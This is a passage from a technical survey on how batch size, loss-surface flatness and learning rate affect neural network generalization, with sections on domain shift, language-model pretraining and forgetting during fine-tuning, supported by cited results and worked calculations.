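The learning rate cannot explain the BERT results, because those 50 runs differed only in random seed. All had similar accuracy on MultiNLI, but their error rates varied widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built so that shared words suggest the wrong answer. In one part of HANS, error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Worst-case sharpness correlated only weakly with these errors (−0.07 to −0.24). Correlations with average-case sharpness reached −0.58 in one part of HANS but were slightly positive in another. HANS tests reliance on a spurious correlation rather than performance in a new domain, but the flatter networks were not reliably better here either.

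At a fixed learning rate and number of epochs, fine-tuning with smaller batches means a higher temperature and more steps. If the CLIP explanation is right, this could give a flatter solution that has nonetheless moved further from the robust features of the pretrained network. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### Two kinds of flatness that disagree

A small model shows why the choice of sharpness measure matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied linear regression in which each effective weight is the product of two trained weights. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, and if the allowed changes are suitably scaled, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the effective weights, while worst-case sharpness equals the size of the largest one.

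Compare a solution with effective weights of 1 and 0 with another whose weights are both 0.6.

| Effective weights | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The first solution is flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. The average-case measure is the better guide if only one input affects the answer, and the worst-case measure is better if both do. It is impossible to tell from the shape of the loss which situation applies. In 200 such models trained on a problem where 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, the average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the two measures could rank solutions in opposite orders.

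A new domain makes the choice harder still, because the features that matter there may differ from those that mattered in training.

### Larger batches in domain generalization

Domain generalization means training a network on several domains so that it works on one it has never seen. A standard test is PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth.

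In *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization*, Segu, Tonioni and Tombari (2020) trained an AlexNet on PACS with three batch sizes and got better results with larger batches. Their method keeps separate batch normalization statistics for each training style. It makes a prediction for a test image with each set of statistics, and gives more weight to predictions from the styles whose statistics are closest to the image's own.

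| Images per training style in each batch | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.7% | 66.5% | 88.9% | 56.0% | 69.3% |
| 32 | 67.9% | 65.7% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 71.3% |
| 64 | 66.7% | 65.7% | 89.5% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points from the smallest batch to the largest. Almost all of this gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose by 10.8 points. The other three styles changed by a point or less between batch sizes 16 and 64.

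Segu and colleagues attribute the gain to better statistics. Averaging over 64 images instead of 16 halves the standard error, so the method can locate each style more precisely. They do not mention retuning the learning rate. If it stayed the same, the largest batch did best even though its temperature was only a quarter as high, but the experiment cannot show whether the weaker gradient noise helped or hurt. Separating the two effects would require computing statistics from 64 images per style and weight updates from only 16, the opposite of ghost batch normalization.

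*Vision and Language Integration for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a method that combines images with word meanings. The method adds a penalty that pushes the features of same-class images in a batch towards a common pattern. It was tested with batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Overall accuracy rose with each increase in batch size, but accuracy on clip art fell.

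The penalty has nothing to compare when an image is the only one of its class in the batch. If the 65 classes were equally common, an image would share the batch with another of its class about 10% of the time at batch size 8, 21% at 16 and 62% at 64. A larger batch therefore applies the penalty to more of the data, which is how Wang and colleagues explain the improvement.

The same problem affects methods that compare the training domains with each other. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, tested two such methods on coloured digits: VREx, which penalizes differences between the domains' average losses, and invariant risk minimization, which is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Both generally became more stable and more accurate as the batch grew. Every run took the same number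 of steps, so runs with larger batches also processed more examples.

Small batches distort such a penalty. Suppose two domains have the same average loss, so the variance between them should be zero, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 1. With 8 examples from each domain, chance alone produces a variance of 0.0625, on average, between the two batch averages. With 2,048 examples from each, it is about 0.0002. With only 8 examples, the network can reduce the penalty by making individual losses more uniform, which has nothing to do with the difference between domains.

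With an ordinary loss, a small batch makes the gradient noisier without changing the objective, as in Hanin and Sun's analysis. But a penalty that depends on the variance or shared pattern of a batch has an average that depends on batch size, so changing the batch size changes the objective. The gains in these experiments are therefore good evidence for using large batches with these particular methods, but little evidence about ordinary training, which has no such penalty.

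### The most robust models of 2022

Large batches were also used to train the most robust models in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022), a survey of more than 200 published image classifiers. A model counted as robust if it reached at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC met this standard on natural shifts such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, and no model met it on artificial shifts such as blur and noise.

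All three models had learned to match images with text, trained on at least 400 million examples with noisy labels, used large networks, and trained long enough to become accurate. No model that lacked any of these four features was robust.

Feuer and colleagues left the role of batch size open. Every highly accurate image-text model they knew of had been trained with very large batches, so they could not separate the effect of batch size from that of the models' other properties. In their best comparison, OpenCLIP models trained with batches of 128 were about as robust as SLIP models trained with batches of 4,096. But the two families also differ in their training objectives, and both were probably still improving. They recommended further tests with batches larger than 4,096.

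In this kind of training, a larger batch also makes the task harder. The network must pick out the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch, so each image has 127 wrong captions in a batch of 128 and 4,095 in a batch of 4,096. Even a clear advantage for large batches would therefore not show that weaker gradient noise improves robustness.

### The case for flatness on new domains

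Some methods designed to find flat minima do well on new domains. SWAD, introduced in 2021, averages the weights from many consecutive steps of one training run, which tends to place the result nearer the middle of a flat region. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of published results for ResNet-50, SWAD reached 70.6% accuracy on Office-Home, while the two best of the other methods from 2021 or earlier each reached 68.1%. On TerraIncognita, a set of wild animal photographs from cameras in different places, SWAD reached 50.0% and the best of those other methods reached 48.6%.

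These results support averaging weights more directly than they support flatness. Averaging reduces the scatter of the final weights, one of the terms in Bradley and colleagues' formula, so it can lower the test loss even if the curvature stays the same. SWAD also works without changing the batch size, so a developer could combine it with large batches.

Gai, Huang and Wu found in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) that language models at flatter minima predicted unfamiliar text better. They changed the architecture of a small transformer so that each layer also passes on a running average of earlier layers' updates, much as momentum does in SGD. They trained each version on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in batches of 480 sequences, then measured perplexity on three other collections of text without further training. They measured sharpness as the trace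 of the Hessian divided by the number of weights.

| Architecture | Sharpness (thousandths) | Perplexity, held-out OpenWebText | Average perplexity, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.316 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| AdamFormer | 0.210 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| TMMFormer | 0.142 | 18.8 | 44.8 |
| YuriiFormer | 0.139 | 18.9 | 44.1 |

The flattest model had the lowest perplexity on the other text and the sharpest had the highest, but the flatter models also had lower perplexity on held-out OpenWebText. TMMFormer's perplexity was 7% lower than the standard transformer's on both, which leaves no extra out-of-distribution benefit to attribute to flatness. YuriiFormer's was 6% lower on OpenWebText and 9% lower on the other text, so it may have a small extra benefit.

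The new architectures also had about 163 million weights, compared with 124 million for the standard transformer, so dividing the trace by the number of weights makes them look flatter. Without that division, YuriiFormer is about 1.7 times as flat as the standard transformer instead of 2.3 times. Gai and colleagues also used SAM to cut TMMFormer's sharpness by more than half, but its loss on held-out OpenWebText rose slightly, from 2.934 to 2.940.

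None of these comparisons isolates the effect of batch size on accuracy in a new domain. To isolate it, researchers would need to use ordinary training at several batch sizes, tune the learning rate for each, and test the networks on data such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17 or the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. They would also need to match the networks' accuracy on data from the training domains, or at least report it, because a network that is better overall will usually also be better on new domains.

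## Single-pass training, language models and fine-tuning

Most of the networks described so far trained on each image many times. A language model usually trains on each piece of text about once during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In this single-pass training, small batches make better use of data but don't lead to better solutions. The large-batch gap returns when developers repeat the text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, usually repeats its data too, but the learning rate seems to matter more there than the batch size.

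### Why fresh data can remove the gap

In single-pass training, each batch is a new random sample from the same distribution as the test data, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the test loss gradient. There is no fixed set of examples to overfit, so the gap between training and test loss is about zero. If large batches give a higher test loss than small ones, it must be because they are less effective at lowering the training loss.

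In the earlier two-example calculation, fresh data also removes SGD's implicit penalty on gradient variance, because the examples are drawn independently. The average movement over two steps then equals that of gradient descent on the test loss, apart from terms in higher powers of the learning rate. This suggests that the penalty helps by offsetting the overfitting caused by reusing examples.

A gap could still remain, because a network's loss has many valleys and noise might influence which one training enters. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) also found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that weight decay can improve single-pass training, so regularization can be useful even when there is nothing to overfit. Experiments are needed to determine whether noise helps.

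### Fresh and repeated data compared

Vyas and colleagues trained three networks at several batch sizes, with fresh data in some runs and repeated data in others:

- a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10
- a ConvNeXt-T, a more recent image classifier, on ImageNet
- GPT-2-small, a language model, on C4, a collection of web text

ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so the "fresh" runs there lasted 10 epochs with augmented images. All comparisons used equal numbers of steps.

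The large-batch runs lowered the test loss faster at first. With repeated data, they then levelled off at a higher loss than the small-batch runs, but with fresh data their loss stayed lower.

Over the same number of steps, a run with batches 16 times as large processes 16 times as many new examples, so the result does not mean that large batches use data better. It does rule out, for these networks, the kind of gap that Smith and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where large batches did worse even with equal numbers of steps. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the only benefit of small batches in single-pass training is that each step takes less computation.

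### The golden path test

A small-batch run could end up with a higher loss because noise sent it to a worse region, or because it follows nearly the same path as a large-batch run but jitters around that path. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden path hypothesis.

To test it, they trained one network with small batches and another with large ones, then raised the first network's batch size to match the second's. If noise had led the first network somewhere worse, its loss should have stayed above the second's. On both CIFAR-5m and C4, the loss dropped sharply and then nearly followed the large-batch curve, sometimes with a delay. When they switched from large batches to small ones, the loss jumped and followed the small-batch curve.

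A valley with one weight shows why the drop is so quick. Let the curvature be 1, the learning rate 0.1 and the variance of the gradient noise 1. Averaged over many runs, the weight follows the noise-free path, but the runs scatter around it with a variance of about 0.053, which adds 0.026 to the loss. If the batch then grows 16-fold, each step removes 19% of the variance left over from the smaller batch, and after 20 steps the extra loss is down to 0.002.

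Vyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for quadratic losses. But a quadratic loss has no separate valleys, so the proof cannot show that real networks stay on one path. The evidence that real networks do so comes from the switching experiments and from the team's finding that networks trained with different amounts of noise made similar predictions once the noise was reduced.

### Wasted data and worse generalization

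With the same amount of training text, a large batch can still give a higher loss because it takes fewer steps. This inefficiency begins beyond the critical batch size. Training on more fresh text would remove the extra loss, which distinguishes it from worse generalization.

A short calculation shows where the waste comes from. Suppose the curvature is c in every direction, |G|² is the squared length of the full gradient, and T is the total variance of the individual examples' gradients. One SGD step with learning rate η lowers the loss on average by

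η × |G|² − ½ × η² × c × (|G|² + T/B)

With the best learning rate for each batch size B, this becomes

(|G|²/2c) × 1/(1 + K/B), where K = T/|G|²

K is called the gradient noise scale, and it is a different quantity from Smith and Le's noise scale.

| Batch size | Progress per step, compared with a noise-free step | Progress per example, compared with a tiny batch |
|---|---|---|
| K/10 | 9% | 91% |
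| K | 50% | 50% |
| 10K | 91% | 9% |

The calculation makes no distinction between training and test data, so the loss of efficiency is purely a matter of optimization.

Developers have used K to estimate the critical batch size, but Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the calculation assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction. Language models usually train with Adam, and their curvature may differ greatly between directions. The researchers therefore measured the critical batch size directly, using saved checkpoints of two OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. From each checkpoint they launched several runs with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss was within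 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

In both models it started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. K was smaller by several orders of magnitude. The tolerance of 0.01 was arbitrary, and the method assumes that a run that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later.

Based on these measurements, Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size grew, up to 4,096 documents. The 1-billion-weight model reached a slightly lower loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer steps. Keskar and colleagues had also found that large batches work well after an initial period of small ones, which they explained by flat minima. For OLMo, changes in the critical batch size are enough to explain the result.

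The critical batch size also depends on how much data the run uses. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chose its batch sizes with a formula from earlier work, in which the critical size in tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47 for a run of D tokens. The formula gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. For OLMo's budget of 600 billion tokens, the result is about 8 million, roughly half the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured late in training.

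### Very small batches and optimizer settings

If small batches waste no data, a batch of one sequence should train a language model at least as well as a large batch on the same text. Earlier studies often found that such small batches did badly, but *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* traces at least some of these failures to a setting in Adam.

Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. The parameter β₂ sets how quickly old gradients fade from that estimate. At a common value of 0.95, a gradient's contribution halves every 13.5 steps. Those steps cover about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but only 13 or 14 with batches of one, so the estimate is very noisy at that batch size.

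The researchers instead kept the half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ to about 0.9999 for a batch size of one, and training remained stable. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which very small and very large batches had both done badly. With a higher β₂, the small batches were no longer at a disadvantage.

They also trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and four optimizers, each tuned separately at every batch size. All four optimizers did best with the smallest batch, and the differences between the optimizers grew with batch size. Every run used the same amount of text, so the small-batch runs took far more steps. This makes the result compatible with that of Vyas and colleagues, who found that large batches did better when the number of steps was equal.

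Batch size can change how optimizers compare. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. Adam performed about equally well at batch sizes of 64, 256 and 1,024. SGD with momentum matched Adam at 64 but fell further behind at each larger size.

SGD learned slowly at large batch sizes, but it caught up considerably when it took more steps. In two longer runs with small batches, on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, SGD finished ahead of Adam. But Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, which probably handicapped Adam at batch sizes as small as 8 and 16. It is safer to conclude that the two optimizers perform similarly at those sizes.

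The same problem may affect comparisons under distribution shift. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did much better than SGD on rare subgroups in text, but they used only one batch size. That advantage might shrink with smaller batches or longer training.

### The gap returns when text repeats

Min found that 64 sequences was the best batch size for repeated training on a billion tokens, and this held for three separately drawn collections of that size. Formulas fitted to single-pass training give batch sizes 2.9 to 4.7 times as large for the same amount of computation.

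Some of Min's runs allow an equal-step comparison like that of Vyas and colleagues. After 3,815 steps, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a slightly lower held-out loss with a batch size of 1,024 (3.128) than with 512 (3.137). After 5,722 steps, the loss was lower with 512 (3.091) than with 1,024 (3.122). By then the model had gone through the text 24 times with the larger batch and 12 times with the smaller one. In single-pass training, a larger batch gives the model more new text in the same number of steps, but here it only repeated the same text more often.

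The gap also depended on how much the presentation of the text changed between epochs. The table gives the best held-out loss for the same model.

| Presentation of the text | Batch size 64 | Batch size 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same order | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences, reshuffled | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Documents rearranged into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |

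Small batches helped less when the presentation varied more. Larger batches also worked better with larger collections of text, as expected if the gap comes from reusing limited data.

Attempts to give large batches the benefits of small ones worked less well than they had for image classifiers. Adding structured noise to the gradients made training unstable, and shrinking the batch during training gave no improvement for the time it took.

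### Equal pretraining loss, different results on new tasks

Held-out text comes from the same distribution as the training text, so none of these comparisons test distribution shift. Using a pretrained model for a new task comes closer to testing it, because the task may involve different inputs or a different question about the same inputs. Models with the same pretraining loss could still perform differently on the new task.

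Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found such differences. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known rules, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train until the models nearly reached it. To test how useful the models' internal features were, the researchers froze each model and trained only a linear classifier on those features.

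The table compares three models on text from an artificial grammar. The new tasks were to identify parts of a sentence's structure. One model had received extra training meant to spoil its features without changing its predictions. The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose features are the correct probabilities for each missing word.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
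|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Deliberately spoiled features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table predicts the text perfectly but has the least useful features. Networks that make similar predictions may therefore still differ in how well they adapt to new tasks, which limits what the golden path experiments can establish.

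In many of these comparisons, the model that performed better was also flatter. On a third task, the ordinary model reached 55.7% accuracy with a Hessian trace of 8.0, while the spoiled one reached 50.2% with a trace of 19.3. Models also became flatter and more accurate on new tasks when training continued after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. Larger models were flatter and transferred better, though size may have helped in other ways.

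Liu and colleagues also explain why noise should make these models flatter even with fresh data. Text is never fully predictable, so the individual gradients do not vanish when a model reaches the lowest possible loss. At that point, the covariance of the gradients equals the Hessian. At a small learning rate, scatter in the weights raises the loss by about a quarter of the temperature times the gradient variance. Added up over all directions, the extra loss is therefore

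(η/4B) × trace of the Hessian

SGD slowly drifts along the valley floor towards places where this is smaller. The drift is weaker for larger batches. The drift per step is also proportional to η², which may be why it has little visible effect on the loss curves of ordinary runs.

The theory implies that small batches should produce more transferable models, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They trained all their models with a batch size of 4,096 and AdamW, while the theory is about SGD. In most of their tests, the new task also used the same kind of text as pretraining.

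One proven result covers a real change in the input distribution. A small transformer first learns to fill in a missing bracket in sequences with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can do this by counting the brackets or by combining many random features. The new task is to compute the difference between the two counts in random, usually unbalanced sequences. The flattest solution counts the brackets, and with enough labelled examples it solves the new task perfectly with high probability. In the other solution, the contributions of many units partly cancel, which raises the trace of the Hessian. The example was designed so that the flat solution is also the useful one, which need not hold for natural text.

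One of Min's experiments may show a similar effect in a more realistic model. It used DiLoCo, in which several processors each take 32 steps with smaller batches before combining their weights. With a total batch size of 1,024, DiLoCo did not consistently lower the held-out loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 43.2% to 45.8% in the longest runs. Min chose the best of four DiLoCo configurations separately for each measure, which favours the method somewhat. Combining weights may also have helped for reasons unrelated to noise.

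### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testing those abilities after fine-tuning measures performance under distribution shift, because the fine-tuning data do not represent them.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a test of general knowledge. The results depended heavily on the learning rate and batch size. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128, the model gained 9.3 points on that test but lost 33.0 points on average across five other tasks. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing.

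Both settings changed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size. Temperature does not explain the result, since it was about 1.6 times higher in the run that showed no forgetting.

A more controlled comparison used a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, on three new tasks: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and answering US law exam questions. Each run lasted two epochs, with a batch size of 16, 32 or 64. Up to a critical learning rate, a batch size of 16 generally matched or exceeded the gains from larger batches and caused no extra forgetting. Above that rate, forgetting became severe and the effect of batch size varied by task.

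Joshi and colleagues attribute the gains to extra steps. Two epochs of the chemistry data take about 334 steps at batch size 16 and 84 at batch size 64. Under Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation for CLIP, more steps at a higher temperature might have erased more of the pretrained features, but no such loss appeared at low learning rates.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, help explain why the learning rate matters so much. They fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion weights, on examples of helpful conversation. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities.

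They found that the change in a model's internal features grows in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Large steps therefore damage the features more for the same reduction in loss. For example, if a step of size a shifts the features by a and lowers the loss by a − ½a², a step of 0.2 shifts the features by about 1.1 for every unit of loss removed, and a step of 1 shifts them by 2.

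Sharpness in the pretrained model had a similar effect to a high learning rate. This may explain catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining improves a model but makes it perform worse after fine-tuning. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in pretraining, which raises the limit on sharpness. In two models trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay, sharpness stayed level and then rose as the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during later fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

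These results don't contradict the earlier finding that the flattest fine-tuned CLIP models did worst on new domains. Fine-tuning disrupts a model less if the model is flat beforehand, whereas flatness afterwards may be a sign that a high learning rate has already disrupted it. Small batches can also keep sharpness low, so pretraining with them might reduce later forgetting, but Rofin and colleagues did not vary the batch size.

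*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting differently, which leads to the different prediction that larger batches reduce it. When a model trains on its own predictions, it receives no new information, so any change in its average predictions counts as forgetting. Suppose a model predicts values spread with a variance of 1 around a weight w. At each step, it moves w a tenth of the way towards the average of B values drawn from its own predictions. After 40 steps, the drift in w has a variance of 0.4 if B is 1, but only 0.025 if B is 16.

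That calculation fixes the number of steps and involves no new task, whereas Joshi and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, used real answers and measured accuracy on old tasks. The random drift is also proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it may have been too small to matter in their runs with low learning rates. Less forgetting is not always better. In Sanati and colleagues' experiments with small networks, learning was fastest at a moderate level of forgetting, because networks that changed too little adapted slowly.
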